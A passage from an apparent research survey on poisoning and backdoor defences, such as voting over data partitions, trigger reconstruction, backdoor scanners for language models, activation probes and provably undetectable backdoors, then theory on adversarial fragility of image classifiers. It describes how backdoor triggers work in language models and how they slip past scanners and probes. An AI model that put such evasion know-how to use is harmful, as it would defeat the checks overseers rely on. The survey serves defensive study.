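Adding a poisoned example cannot move clean examples to other parts, because the formula ignores everything else in the dataset. The poison can therefore corrupt only one classifier and change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 700 votes for "cat", 250 for "dog" and 50 for other classes. In the worst case, a poisoned example turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap of 450 by two. The attacker therefore needs

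(700 − 250)/2 = 225

poisoned examples just to produce a tie. Altering an existing example can affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so about 112 altered examples could have the same effect. The proof also requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

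The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. The last column of the table shows how many training examples could be added or removed while the predictions for at least half of the test images stayed the same.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
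| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier learns from only about 50 images, and the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack. Using more parts raises the maximum guarantee, which is k/2 for k parts, but weaker classifiers agree less often, so the actual guarantee can shrink.

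Voting works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly if an attacker changed 392 labels. But it assumes that the images are clean, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who adds stickers to them.

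This defence requires too much data and computation for large language models. At the ratio of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. If these were divided among 1,000 models, each would get 260 million, enough for only 13 million weights. Models that small would make poor chatbots, and a vote could not supply knowledge that none of them had. To train 1,000 full-sized models, the developer would need 260 trillion tokens and 1,000 times the computation, and would then have to run all of them for every answer. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee protection against at most 500 poisoned documents.

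A much better guarantee may not exist. If a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can be split into only about N/n parts large enough to learn from. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Better protection would then have to come mainly from larger datasets or from models that learn from fewer examples.

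Differential privacy, which developers normally use to protect personal data, also limits the influence of each training example, typically by adding noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, say 1.1. Ten poisoned examples can then make a given wrong answer at most 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, times as likely. For 250 examples, the limit is more than 20 billion times, which is too weak to be useful. A factor closer to 1 requires more noise, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that differentially private models may be less accurate.

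### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model often cannot check its training data. One option is to search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger. For each class c of an image classifier, the search looks for a pattern t that solves

minimise the size of t such that f(x with t added) = c for most clean images x.

If a much smaller pattern is enough to make the model assign inputs to one class than to the others, somebody may have planted a trigger for that class. Neural Cleanse was the first system to reconstruct triggers, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

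TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, started in 2020 and had research teams compete to detect backdoors. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it took a lot of computing power. Some teams instead looked for statistical anomalies in the weights, which is fast but works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

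Reese and colleagues also found what they call natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses in networks that nobody poisoned. For example, a network trained on pictures of cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. The universal changes that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for ordinary networks exploit a similar weakness. Finding a pattern that works like a trigger therefore shows that an attacker could exploit the network, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

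Most reconstruction methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, so they have difficulty if it changes with the input or is something meaningful, such as a style of writing. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until researchers substantially reworked them. Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that backdoors in large language models remained an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

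### Scanning language models

A month later, a Microsoft team reported progress on part of this problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner for language models whose weights the defender has. Instead of searching through all possible texts, the scanner gets the model to reveal its own poison. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the procedure:

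1. Prompt the model with special tokens that normally structure a chat. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of their poisoned training examples, which may include the trigger.
2. Pick out suspicious phrases from these fragments.
3. Test the phrases in prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Rank the phrases by how much they behave like triggers.

The scanner looks for three signs in how the model reacts to a trigger. First, the trigger tokens attract the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the next prediction.) Second, the output becomes much less random, because a prompt that could have had many answers now has only one. Third, part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner may not need to recover all of it.

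*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the test results, which cover models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. These backdoors are harder because the output varies.

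Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the thirteen about once in 18 tries. Developers can check an alarm fairly easily by trying the suggested trigger. The scanner's performance against real attackers is more uncertain, because the researchers planted the test backdoors themselves. A model backdoored by a few hundred documents scattered through its initial training might leak less of the poisoned data.

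An attacker can also train a model not to react to incomplete triggers. Even without such training, Souly and colleagues' backdoored models usually behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another detector on two models that other researchers had backdoored. For one, the detector's top suggestions closely resembled the trigger. For the other, whose trigger was a passage of Shakespeare, it suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of these suggestions activated the backdoors, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search for the triggers.

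*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a smaller test, which used one model with 8 billion weights and collected 40 responses to five prompts, half with the trigger and half without. A test like this can't show whether the detector works on other models or other backdoors. Detection also depends on which signal is measured. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how narrowly models focus their attention on average, and found no consistent difference between clean and backdoored models. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding, which concerns the attention pattern when the trigger is in the prompt.

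### Monitoring the model's internal signals

A defender can also wait for the trigger to appear and try to detect its effect inside the model. One way to do this is with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's outputs, or activations. The defender computes the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and chooses weights that separate the two sets. When the model is in use, the probe scores each new input, and a high score raises an alarm.

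*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues tested such probes in 2024 on models with a planted backdoor. The probes identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the prompts used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, not the share of alarms that are correct. If one input in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged one normal input in a thousand, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. The probe can also detect a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so it cannot show before release that a model has none.

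Detecting the trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, and activating some features produced French or German without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their task was easier than inspecting an unfamiliar model.

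### Training the backdoor away

To repair a model, developers can prune suspicious units or train it further on clean data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted to make a model switch to German, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents often survived clean training.

Ordinary training may never activate the backdoor, so it may do little to remove it. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite those changes. The defender needs an idea of the behaviour to remove, but doesn't need to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version removed backdoors better in the models tested.

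Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. A defender who knows the trigger can easily test whether a repair stopped it from working. Without the trigger, a failed repair may look the same as a successful one on every test.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it so that no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. For example, a bank might hire a company to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the answer it wants by making a small change to any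 application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

The proof covers two cases. In the first, the bank can only send queries to the classifier. The company can then plant a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks each input for a hidden signature. If it finds a valid one, it gives the answer the company chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. However, someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check.

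The second construction works even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the initial random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. These numbers look random to any efficient test. This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. Random Fourier features are randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input, and training only determines how to add them up. Nobody has proved the same for deep networks trained in the usual way. The bank could also prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and verifying that the company used them correctly, although this would take a lot of computation.

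Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoors can survive further training, but left open whether the others can. They also draw a consequence for evasion. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the altered classifier would then have an adversarial example nearby, but no efficient test could distinguish the altered classifier from the robust one. An efficient verifier that certified the robust classifier would therefore also certify the altered one.

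An attacker who can only contribute data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker can convey that rule only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples. If the model does learn the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

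Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more accurate together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which are hard to get before an attack. The proof doesn't cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised, and it applies to reconstructing the rule but not to detecting or removing the backdoor.

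### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no test can find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to see them. Their defence runs the model on random other inputs instead of the suspicious one, then uses the results to calculate the answer for the suspicious input.

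Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 99, and the right answer is the last two digits of 3x. The defender knows that the rule multiplies x by a fixed number and keeps the last two digits, but not what that number is. The model is wrong on at most 5 of the 100 inputs, including x = 40, where a backdoor makes it output 7 instead of 20. The defender picks a random number, say 91, and runs the model on 91 and 49, because their sum, 140, ends in 40. The model outputs 73 and 47, which add up to 120, and the last two digits give the right answer, 20.

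Each of the two inputs, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the attacker cannot predict which inputs to corrupt. The chance that one or both answers are wrong is at most 10%, and repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Randomised smoothing also combines several answers, but it is less suitable here because it uses only inputs close to the original. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers on all of those nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

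The 2024 paper proves that versions of this defence work for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defence makes no assumptions about the model that the defender cannot check. The repaired answers are accurate on average, though not guaranteed to be correct for every input, and they are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. For photographs and ordinary language, nobody knows a rule for calculating the right answer to one input from the answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems.

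## Is the fragility inherent to current architectures?

People who call the fragility inherent can mean at least four things: that high-dimensional geometry makes every classifier vulnerable, that robustness takes more data or more weights than developers use, that a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to find, or that the design of today's networks is at fault. A new architecture would be the obvious remedy only in the last case.

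### Geometry that applies to every classifier

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that cuts the space in half. For example, all possible images with 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1 can be divided by whether their average is above or below 0.5. Two random images are typically about 23 apart in ℓ2 distance, but each is typically only 0.29 from the boundary. A random image's average is typically so close to 0.5 that shifting every value by 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps, moves it across the boundary.

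Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that no choice of boundary avoids this. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to some class. Let U be the peak density of that class, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole space. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected.)

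Everything outside the class's region fills at least half the space. By a geometric theorem called an isoperimetric inequality, all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the space must then lie within ε of that outside area. Images that are safe from the attack must come from the remaining fraction. Since the density of the class never exceeds U, the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U times that fraction.

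Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. For this ε, the safe fraction of the space is about 7 in a million, so a class with U = 1 has almost no safe images. But once U exceeds about 150,000, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Even a small restriction on the images can push U past that limit. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the space, except that no value reached the highest of 256 brightness levels, U would be (256/255)^3072, or about 167,000.

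The theorem also assumes an ℓ2 attacker, who may concentrate the whole change on a few values. It implies practically nothing about an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even for U = 1, and Shafahi and colleagues found that a better proof would not help much. The reason is that a classifier can look only at whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker with this budget can then change its answer on only about 6% of evenly spread images.

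Other proofs start from the mistakes a classifier already makes. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out in a suitable way. An inequality from Shafahi and colleagues implies that if images filled the space evenly and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, 98% of all images would lie within a distance of 1.74 from one of its mistakes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, lists several proofs of this type, all of which rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of most points to lie near any set that is not too small.

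### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The word "concentration" causes some confusion here, because these theorems don't apply to data that are concentrated in the everyday sense, meaning packed into small parts of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such data localised.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised and far enough apart. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then give each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. If it handles the overlaps carefully, it fails under attack on at most a share δ + γ of the images, or 3% if δ is 1% and γ is 2%.

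They also proved a partial converse, that a useful robust classifier requires at least one class to be localised. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. In a 3,072-dimensional ball, only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume lie more than 1% of the radius from the surface. Images that an attacker cannot push out of their region must therefore come from a tiny core.

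Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured whether real images are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to tell which generator had made a picture. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its images vary, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n,

where n is the number of values per image. For seed photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80. That corresponds to a volume of about 10^(−1,067), and the peak density of a class inside such a box is at least 10^1,067, against the 150,000 at which the theorem stops applying. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ had risen to 2.91.

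The boxes are probably too small, because each seed class had only 300 photographs. The researchers expanded these to at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them, but this can't reproduce all the variety of real seeds. Even so, the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply. A more serious problem is that the images of all the classes together also fit into a tiny box (λ = 0.43 for the 32 × 32 seeds). The measurement therefore doesn't show that the classes are separate, only that they are localised, and Pal and colleagues' guarantee requires both. The best evidence for separation is still Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are about 54 brightness steps apart.

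### Why do attacks get easier at higher resolution?

If geometry doesn't rule out robust classifiers of photographs, more pixels need not make them harder to build, but in practice networks for larger images are easier to fool by one common measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the pictures in each collection to four sizes and trained 64 networks per collection. At each size, they trained four architectures, both without a defence and with each of three defences. The table gives the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change per value is a root mean square, in brightness steps, and the total ℓ2 length assumes brightness values from 0 to 1.

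| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value shrinks, but the total length grows because the larger image has 39 times as many values. Both measures are valid, though the change per value is probably closer to what a person would notice.

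Shafahi and colleagues studied the effect of higher resolution alone. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the ℓ2 distance at which no classifier is safe grows by exactly the factor b. This limit on robustness is therefore no worse when measured by change per pixel. Ordinary networks still became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts.

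The number of input values also explains little about why some tasks are harder to defend than others. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, yet networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images within each class.

A simple construction suggests the same for real photographs. A network for 400 × 400 images could first average neighbouring pixels down to 64 × 64, then pass the result to a smaller network built for that size. Averaging cannot increase the root-mean-square change, so the combined network would withstand at least as large a change per value as the smaller one. It would lose the accuracy that comes from fine detail, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that low-resolution networks were typically less accurate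 on clean images. The extra dimensions therefore don't force networks to become more fragile. Training probably makes them fragile by leading them to rely on the extra detail, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to geometry, the data or the architecture.

An attacker had considerable control over which wrong answer the same networks gave. Forcing a chosen class took changes only about 1.5 to 2 times as large, on average, as causing any error. The paper proves that this extra size becomes negligible in high dimensions if the peak density of each class is limited, but its own measurements contradict that assumption.

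### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to resist attacks can take many more examples than learning to be accurate. In their model, the average image of one class is a list θ of d numbers, each about 1 in size, and the average image of the other class is −θ. Each image is its class average plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ in every value.

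Suppose d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph, and σ = 12. A learner who has seen only one example can use it as the weights. The noise in each weight is about 12 times as large as the signal, but over 150,528 values the signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels, so the classifier is right about 99.6% of the time. An attacker who may shift each value by 0.25 can exploit the noise in the weights. Each value adds 1 on average to the score of the correct class, but the attacker can subtract an average of about 2.4 (0.25 times the size of the weight), which makes the classifier almost always wrong. If the learner averages 12 examples instead, the weights contain much less noise and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

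In general, for noise on the order of d^(1/4), a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

is enough for a robust classifier in this model. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, every learning method has a robust error of nearly one half, however much computing power it uses. This is a real obstacle, but not an impossibility, since collecting more examples removes it.

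The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of image and on what the designer builds into the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model whose values are all −1 or 1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, this time roughly in proportion to d. But if the classifier first rounds each value to −1 or 1, it erases any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why digit-recognition networks were the first to become robust. Photographs contain many intermediate values, and some always lie close enough to a rounding threshold for an attacker to push them across it.

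Schmidt and colleagues also found evidence of a data shortage in practice. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Later results fit this explanation, because networks trained on millions of additional synthetic images now exceed 70% test accuracy under attack. These results also suggest that more data will not be enough with current methods, since accuracy levels off near 90% in the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted.

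### More weights

A network can also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit their training data smoothly, meaning that a small change to the input cannot change the output much. They proved that this takes about d times as many weights as merely fitting the data. More exactly, if a network with p weights fits n examples with noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, then the largest factor by which it stretches a change is at least on the order of

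√(nd/p).

The proof works by counting possible functions. It assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match n noisy labels by chance. If its output changes by at most L times the change in its input, the probability is around e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, so we can expect one to match only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

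The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so nd is about 190 billion. For a network with 100 million weights, the formula gives a stretching factor of about 44, times an unknown constant. Taken literally, this would explain why ordinary ImageNet networks are fragile, and robust ones would need hundreds of billions of weights.

There are several reasons not to take it literally. It again assumes isoperimetry, meaning that the data are spread out. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough, without the factor d. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that paper's lower bound for general bounded data grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. *Does Order Matter* also reports that Das and colleagues have since extended the law from squared error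 to the losses that classifiers normally use, so switching to one of those losses does not avoid the law.

The law also doesn't apply to networks that don't fit the noise in the labels. The ImageNet transformer of Wang, Li and colleagues reaches a robust accuracy of 71.0% with about as many weights as training images, far fewer than nd. A network with enough weights can still be fragile. In the setting that Frei and colleagues studied, gradient descent finds a fragile solution however wide the network is.

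### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose every image shows its class both as a faint mark and as a bold, encrypted pattern. A network quickly learns to read the mark and becomes perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase the mark with a small change. The bold pattern survives the attack, so someone with the key could write a robust classifier that reads it, but a learner without the key would have to break the encryption.

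In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn if nobody attacks it. A modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier for this task, but they proved that no efficient algorithm can find one if it learns only from averages over the data. This restriction matters because gradient descent also works with averages of gradients over many examples.

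Pal and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a general method for finding one. Checking whether a candidate is robust could also be infeasible, as Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors show.

Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in this sense. The tasks in these proofs were designed to be hard, and adversarial training, which uses ordinary gradient descent, finds partly robust networks for photographs.

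### Random convolutional networks

Most image networks are convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that such networks are fragile when their weights are random, as they are before training. For any given input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the network's answer with at least 95% probability. The length of this step does not grow with the size of the image, while the length of a typical input grows with √d, where d is the number of values in the input. The change is therefore on the order of 1/√d of the input's length. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, 1/√d is about 0.26%, although the proof does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

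The network has two classes, and the sign of its score decides between them. With high probability, three things are true:

1. The score is small, at most a in size.
2. The gradient of the score with respect to the input has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of the input.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. A more technical version of the argument covers a single straight step. An attacker can do essentially no better than the 1/√d rate, because even a random weighted sum needs a change of about that size.

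Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. A 2025 proof had already shown that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, but they were farther from the original input, and the proof gave no way to find them. The new proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth non-linear step. The smoothness condition excludes the most common non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for it too.

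Networks with random weights are a poor guide to trained ones. A random network has not learned to favour either answer, so its score is close to zero for every input, and a small change to the input is enough to change its answer. Training moves the scores of training images away from zero and can also make the gradient smaller. Whether the trained network is robust depends on the training objective. Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% for an ordinarily trained WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% with adversarial training of the same type of network. Both networks started from random weights.

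Some of the randomness may survive training, though. In the first layer, each training example changes a unit's weights by a multiple of that example. If none of the training images vary in some direction, the weights keep their random starting values in that direction, which an attacker can exploit. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Melamed and colleagues that two-layer networks trained on low-dimensional data are fragile. If leftover random weights cause the fragility, smaller starting weights should reduce it without changing the architecture.

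### A gap of √d to the best classifier

Gao and colleagues compare networks with the best possible classifier instead of with random noise. Suppose there are 10,000 random points in 10,000 dimensions, each with its own label. The points are about 141 apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest point withstands any change shorter than about 70. A change of length about 2 is typically enough to fool a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others at each point. In d dimensions, the network is about √d times as fragile as the nearest-point classifier.

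This happens because the output for one label must be zero at the 9,999 other points. Only one direction is at right angles to all of them, so the output can depend only on that direction. The labelled point has a length of about 100, but its component in that direction is only about 1, and an attacker has to change only that component. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

However, the nearest-point classifier is itself a linear network. The point xᵢ nearest to an input x is the one with the largest

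xᵢ · x − ‖xᵢ‖²/2,

which is a weighted sum plus a constant. In this example, the fragility therefore comes from requiring outputs of exactly 0 and 1, not from the architecture.

The paper also gives results for multi-layer linear networks, and a local approximation for non-linear ones. In experiments with 12 dimensions, trained non-linear networks had about 33% of the robustness of the best classifier, close to 1/√12, or 29%. Gao and colleagues also tested four ImageNet pictures of English springers. Making a classifier label them Afghan hounds took changes of only 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture. Four pictures is a very small sample, and nobody knows whether the best possible classifier would put its boundary halfway between two photographs.

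### Does a different architecture help?

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use attention to determine how the patches influence one another. They are the main alternative to convolutional networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested three convolutional networks and a classifier built on CLIP's transformer. For the food photographs, these were the changes per value, in brightness steps, that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly:

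| Network | Ordinary training, 64 × 64 | Ordinary training, 400 × 400 | Adversarial training, 64 × 64 | Adversarial training, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| MobileNet | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet | 0.86 | 0.23 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With ordinary training, changing each pixel value by less than one brightness step was enough to fool every architecture tested, and the most robust architecture withstood changes about twice as large as the least robust did. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 about five times as robust, so in that case training mattered more than architecture. Architecture still affected how much a network gained from adversarial training.

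The comparison is unfair to transformers. CLIP's encoder was trained on different data, and the researchers kept it frozen, so adversarial training probably changed only the small classifier on top. CLIP also resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels. No architecture was best on every task. For the 400 × 400 generated pictures, the most robust combination was JPEG compression followed by CLIP.

Transformers have the highest published robust accuracies on ImageNet, but they reached them with adversarial training and very large amounts of data, and switching to a transformer did not make KataGo secure. Fragility isn't limited to deep networks either, since simple linear classifiers can be just as easy to fool.

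Hava Siegelmann of the University of Massachusetts, who started a US defence research programme on deception of AI, considers the weakness intrinsic to deep learning. As Communications of the ACM reports, she argues that all deep networks share it because they are trained the same way, by passing output errors back through the layers, whatever their architecture. She would prefer systems that choose which questions to ask instead of learning from examples picked by others.

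### Human vision

By definition, people can still recognise the animal in an adversarial photograph. They therefore classify these images robustly, so geometry does not make every classifier fail on them. Pal and colleagues likewise cite human vision as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy. The brain also recognises a picture in a fraction of a second, so running a robust classifier need not take an enormous amount of computation.

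Training a robust network may still be hard. Evolution shaped the visual system over hundreds of millions of years, and a child then spends years exploring moving, three-dimensional scenes. A network trained on labelled still photographs gets much less information. Human vision therefore doesn't show that current training methods could produce a robust network from the data they normally use.

Human robustness has also been tested less thoroughly than that of networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, so researchers can test people only on images optimised against networks. Salvatore and colleagues consider human vision far more robust than any network, but add that this may show only that people resist the changes that work on networks. Bruce Draper, who later ran the programme that Siegelmann started, points out in Communications of the ACM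 that camouflage fools people too, and that the only surprise is that different things fool machines.

Image changes designed to fool networks also have some effect on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people pictures for a fraction of a second and found that changes that transferred well between networks also influenced how people classified the pictures. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a bias even without the time pressure. For example, when people had to choose which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, they tended to pick the one altered towards "cat", although neither picture contained one. This slight bias is much weaker than a confident wrong answer, but it suggests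 that people also respond to some of the faint patterns that networks use. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that the bias more likely comes from statistical regularities in natural images than from the detailed architecture of the networks.
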